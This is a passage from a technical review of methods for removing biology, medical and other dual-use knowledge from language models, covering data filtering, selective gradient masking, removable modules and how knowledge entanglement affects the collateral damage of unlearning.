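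A slowdown also doesn't measure how much medical knowledge a model has in absolute terms. Rathi and Radford's largest models were trained with about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and token filtering still slows it by a factor of 7,000. Its medical loss would match that of an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is about 36 times as many as the study's largest unfiltered model used, so the filtered model would have more medical knowledge than that baseline.

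The trend could also reverse. If a tenth of a 10-trillion-token corpus is medical and a filter misses a tenth of that, 100 billion medical tokens remain, more than the entire 36-billion-token training set of the 1.8-billion-parameter models. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a subject from a few examples the filter misses, or from documents that a search tool adds to the prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

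Medicine also suits this method because it has a distinctive vocabulary that a token filter can find, whereas no particular token in an ordinary bug fix teaches hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones (its example is offensive and defensive cybersecurity) and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter has approved.

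Behaviour may be even harder to filter out. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments in which researchers ranked 25,000 fine-tuning documents by their estimated influence on a behaviour, removed the top 10 percent and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing the same number of documents at random. The experiments filtered only the fine-tuning data, so they don't show what filtering from the start of training would achieve. But they suggest that a behaviour can depend on small contributions from many documents, in which case a filter would have little to select even with a perfect label for each token.

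## Confining biology to a removable part of the network

Filters leave in the passages that their classifiers miss. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative called selective gradient masking. The model trains on all the text, but biology text changes only a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Another group later used the technique to test whether the capability tax depends on how a network stores its knowledge.

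### Reserving part of the network

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a layer of hidden units, which process each token separately. In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every block for biology. These reserved parts contain about 4 million of the model's 254 million weights, or 1.7 percent.

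Each training step has two passes. The forward pass computes the model's predictions and their loss. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss, and the optimiser then moves the weights to lower the loss. Selective gradient masking alters one of these passes, depending on the label of the text:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
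|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Ordinary | Gradients of unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Labelled as another subject | Reserved weights set to zero | Ordinary | Unreserved only |
| Unlabelled | Ordinary | Ordinary | All |

The rule for other subjects trains the network to work without its reserved part. After training, the researchers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

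Selective masking is a variant of gradient routing, a 2024 method. The original version blocked gradients on their way back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights. Selective masking computes every gradient normally and then discards the unwanted ones. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, a model trained with the original version performed about as well as a filtered model only 20 percent of the way through training.

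Filtering guarantees that the weights contain no more information about biology than the remaining text does. Masking has no such guarantee, because the reserved weights take part in the forward pass on unlabelled text and so influence how the other weights change. Information from biology articles could reach the unreserved weights this way, and only experiments can show how much does.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the reserved part

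Articles on other subjects often contain some unlabelled biology, and no rule determines where the model stores it. But a hidden unit's weights receive large updates from a text only if the unit is active on that text and affects the predictions. After some training on labelled biology, the units reserved for biology respond strongly to it, so unlabelled biology changes them too. As they become better at predicting it, less error remains for the other weights to correct. Researchers call this effect absorption.

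Shilov and colleagues tested masking on a model with 64 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories in English and Spanish. They aimed to remove Spanish and deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the Spanish loss dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through, but it fell more slowly with masking. When 1 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the masked model's Spanish loss was almost as high as that of a perfectly filtered model, but its English loss was only about as good as the filtered model's had been 80 percent of the way through training.

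To look for absorption directly, the researchers measured how much each story would change the two groups of weights without masking. Spanish stories would change the reserved weights much more than English stories would. Both languages would change the unreserved weights by similar amounts, with English changing them slightly more. Unlabelled Spanish therefore changes the unreserved weights, even though they learn little Spanish from it. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

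To estimate how much Spanish the unreserved weights learned, they also trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish, and found the amount that gave the same Spanish loss as the masked model. In one run with 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, the masked model did as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio of these two token counts leakage, although it is not a mutual information. It was 0.7 percent in this run, and for a filter it is 100 percent by definition.

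At 64 million parameters, this ratio stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take the trend as a sign that masking will work better at larger scales. But the largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so the equivalent number of Spanish tokens still grew unless the ratio fell at least eightfold. English and Spanish also share few words, which probably makes them easier to separate than biology and medicine.

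### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The main experiment used 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned 3.7 percent of the text to biology. The adjacent fields were medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, and general knowledge was tested on articles about culture, geography, history and society. A random tenth of the non-biology text had a label for masking, and the rest was unlabelled.

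Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed the adjacent fields. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models got extra training on the remaining text. The table shows how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach each final loss, relative to the full unfiltered run:

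| Test text | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% less | 95% less | 96% less |
| Adjacent fields | 38% less | 7% less | 67% less |
| General knowledge | 5% less | 10% more | 15% more |

The loss of biology knowledge was equivalent to a slowdown of about 100-fold with masking, 20-fold with the weak filter and 25-fold with the strict one. The masking figure is approximate because it corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 25 million parameters, and the smallest one the researchers trained had 34 million. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to losing 5 or 6 percent of the training compute (the paper gives both figures).

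Masking left the model worse at biology than the strict filter did, and better at the adjacent fields of medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At least part of the strict filter's damage to performance in those fields was therefore avoidable. The weak filter did less damage there than masking, but it also left the model better at biology. Shilov and colleagues used checkpoints from earlier in training to compare masking with the weak filter at equal loss on the adjacent fields, and masking still gave the higher biology loss. Even the weak filter made the model slightly worse at the adjacent fields, although the model trained on more text about them, which suggests that they depend on some biology.

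To guard against unfamiliar vocabulary, which complicated the medical results, the researchers adjusted every model's overall tendency to predict each token before measuring the losses. The adjustment, which used both biology and other text, corrects a model that gives "mitochondria" too low a probability everywhere, but not one that is unfamiliar with how biologists write. After the adjustment, the loss was still higher across a wide range of biology tokens.

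Biology knowledge removed by masking was also hard to restore. The researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the unfiltered model's. This took 92 million biology tokens after masking or strict filtering and 85 million after weak filtering. The original training data contained about 137 million. A model treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on unwanted text, needed only 13 million. But the masked model recovered faster at first than a weakly filtered model with similar general knowledge, so masking may have removed some of its biology only superficially.

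Trusted users could receive the full version, with the reserved part intact. In the main experiment, this version was poor at biology, with a loss that an unfiltered model would reach with 85 percent less compute. Reserving 256 hidden units per block and masking fewer of the other weights reduced this figure to 30 percent. But after the reserved part was deleted, the biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 88 percent less compute, compared with 99 percent less in the main experiment. Looser isolation thus let the full version learn biology better but left more biology knowledge in the model after deletion.

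### Several removable modules

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several domains at once. They added four modules of hidden units to every block, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module, and in their 800-million-parameter model it also updated the shared weights half the time.

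When all the text had labels, deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering did. Roland and colleagues then removed half the labels. On the excluded domains, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model 85 percent of the way through training, while the model with deleted modules did only as well as one 60 percent of the way through. They leave open how well deletion works when label errors aren't random. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of virology paper, and the knowledge in those papers might then never end up in the virology module.

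*Gradient routing* can also isolate behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), a detector flags examples of unintended behaviour during reinforcement learning. These examples update only a removable set of added weights, and the updates are twice the usual size.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work on modules, warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The entanglement could come from the subjects themselves, if one can't be understood without the other, or from the way a particular network stores them.

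### Six models trained on the same text

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied how the network stores its knowledge while keeping the training text the same. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using the same reserved heads and hidden units as Shilov and colleagues. One model trained normally, and the others used selective gradient masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training. They never deleted the reserved part, because they used masking only to control how entangled biology was with other knowledge.

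To measure entanglement, they took 1,024 passages from each domain and averaged the final hidden states over each passage. Scaling these averages to the same length gave a cloud of points for each domain. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them.
- The maximum mean discrepancy, which is closely related to HSIC, compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of the points.
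- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points would have to move to make them match.

On all three measures, more masking separated biology further from the other subjects, with the largest change between 40 and 60 percent masking. The adjacent fields also separated from the remaining subjects, but by a quarter to a third as much.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to each model, without using information about which weights were reserved. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, especially on tokens the model predicts confidently, while lowering it on other text. Weight divergence regularisation trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values.

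For each method, the researchers compared the models at settings that raised the biology loss by 0.4 nats per token, and measured how much the loss on other text rose. The table compares the models with at least 60 percent masking to the one with none:

| Unlearning method | Added loss on retained text | Added loss on adjacent fields |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
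| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The results for weight divergence regularisation are uncertain because the error ranges of the models overlap. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage to retained text as weight divergence regularisation, so a fourfold reduction makes very little difference. None of the methods trained on the adjacent fields, so nothing protected those fields directly.

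### A tax that depends on the network

All six models trained on the same articles, so the correlation between biology and other subjects makes the same amount of loss unavoidable for each of them. If the same amount of forgetting causes four times as much loss in one network as in another, at least three-quarters of the larger loss comes from how the first network stores its knowledge, or from the unlearning method's inability to deal with it.

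A calculation with a single weight shows how this can happen. Suppose the weight already has the best value for general text, so a small change δ raises the general loss by only ½bδ². The same change raises the biology loss by aδ. Raising the biology loss by 0.4 nats requires δ = 0.4/a, which adds 0.08·b/a² to the general loss. With a = b = 1, the general loss rises by 0.08 nats. If general text depends less on this weight, so that b = 0.25, it rises by 0.02 nats, and if only biology uses the weight, it doesn't rise at all. The networks in these cases could make identical predictions before unlearning.

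Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may change more than entanglement. For example, it concentrates biology in a small group of weights. Biology text produces large gradients in those weights, so gradient ascent could mainly change them without information about where they are. The benefit would then come from where the network stores biology, and the separation between the clouds might be incidental. This would weaken the case that entanglement is the cause, but the tax would still depend on the network's internal organisation.

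A more serious problem is that the models probably differed in their knowledge of biology before unlearning. The researchers measured every change from each model's own loss at that point. The fully masked model had the same settings as Shilov and colleagues' main model, which was poor at biology even with its reserved part intact. The fully masked model therefore probably had less biology knowledge to remove, and a rise of 0.4 nats may not represent the same loss of knowledge as in the ordinary model. Comparing the models at the same final biology loss would test this. The measurements also leave out any general ability lost to masking during training, so the total loss of general ability may have fallen by less than a factor of four.

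The results from the six models give some support to the entanglement explanation. Masking rose in equal steps, but entanglement changed most between 40 and 60 percent, and the damage from weighted gradient ascent fell in the same range. The RMU results fit less well, because the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the least entangled ones. The overall pattern also agrees with the earlier finding that embeddings with better-separated gender and profession lose less when an eraser removes gender, although those embeddings came from models with different training data.

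The experiment is therefore good evidence that part of the tax is avoidable, but the factor of four is only a rough guide to how much. It also shows that a developer can reduce the tax of unlearning before choosing an unlearning method, if it knows during training which domain it may later need to remove.

### Entanglement in other unlearning research

Earlier researchers noticed that unlearning damages related knowledge most. *TOFU* (2024) tested this by making models forget facts about some invented authors. As one 7-billion-parameter model forgot, its answers got much worse about the other invented authors and somewhat worse about real authors. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), which introduced the variance entanglement score, divided data into forget and retain sets with low, medium or high entanglement. Every unlearning method did worse when entanglement was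 higher. But changing the division also changes how much the two sets really have in common, so this experiment can't separate unavoidable loss from loss due to the network.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, changed the unlearning method. They divide the retained data into an adjacent part and a remote part, because an average over all of it can hide the damage to the adjacent part. For example, if an image classifier has to forget one kind of animal within a broader category, the other animals in that category are adjacent. Their method has two stages:

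1. Raise the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on remote data at its original level. This usually damages the adjacent data.
2. Lower the loss on adjacent data, using only changes to the weights that leave the average losses on the forget set and remote data the same, to a first approximation.

In the initial version of the second stage, the model's accuracy on the forget set unexpectedly rose even though its average loss there stayed constant. Forgotten examples that resembled the adjacent data became easy to recognise again, but the average loss didn't reveal this because the loss on other examples rose sharply. Cheng and colleagues fixed the problem by also penalising changes in the distribution of losses across the forget set.

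The damage may also be predictable before unlearning is run. *PreUnlearn* (2026) groups related Wikipedia passages into forget and retain sets to study which forget sets will cause the most collateral damage. It cites evidence that standard benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this damage.

Entanglement also affects whether a model really forgets a fact, and the direction of the effect depends on the method. Shah and colleagues measured entanglement by how closely the people and things in a question are connected in the source text, such as the Harry Potter novels. One of their methods trains the model to give generic answers. Models trained this way still recalled the more entangled facts more often, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.33. The other method directly raises the loss on the facts, and it left models recalling the more entangled facts less often, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25.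 Shah and colleagues suggest that entangled facts share weights with many other facts to be forgotten, so each update damages them again.

To test for a causal effect, they reworded questions to mention more closely connected people and things without changing what the questions asked. After rewording, correct answers rose from 11 to 69 percent in models treated with the first method and fell from 13 to 4 percent in models treated with the second. But the rewording may also have supplied useful clues. Before any rewording, models treated with the second method answered 37 percent of the highly entangled questions correctly and only 13 percent of the less entangled ones. This doesn't fit their account, because a negative correlation would produce the opposite pattern.
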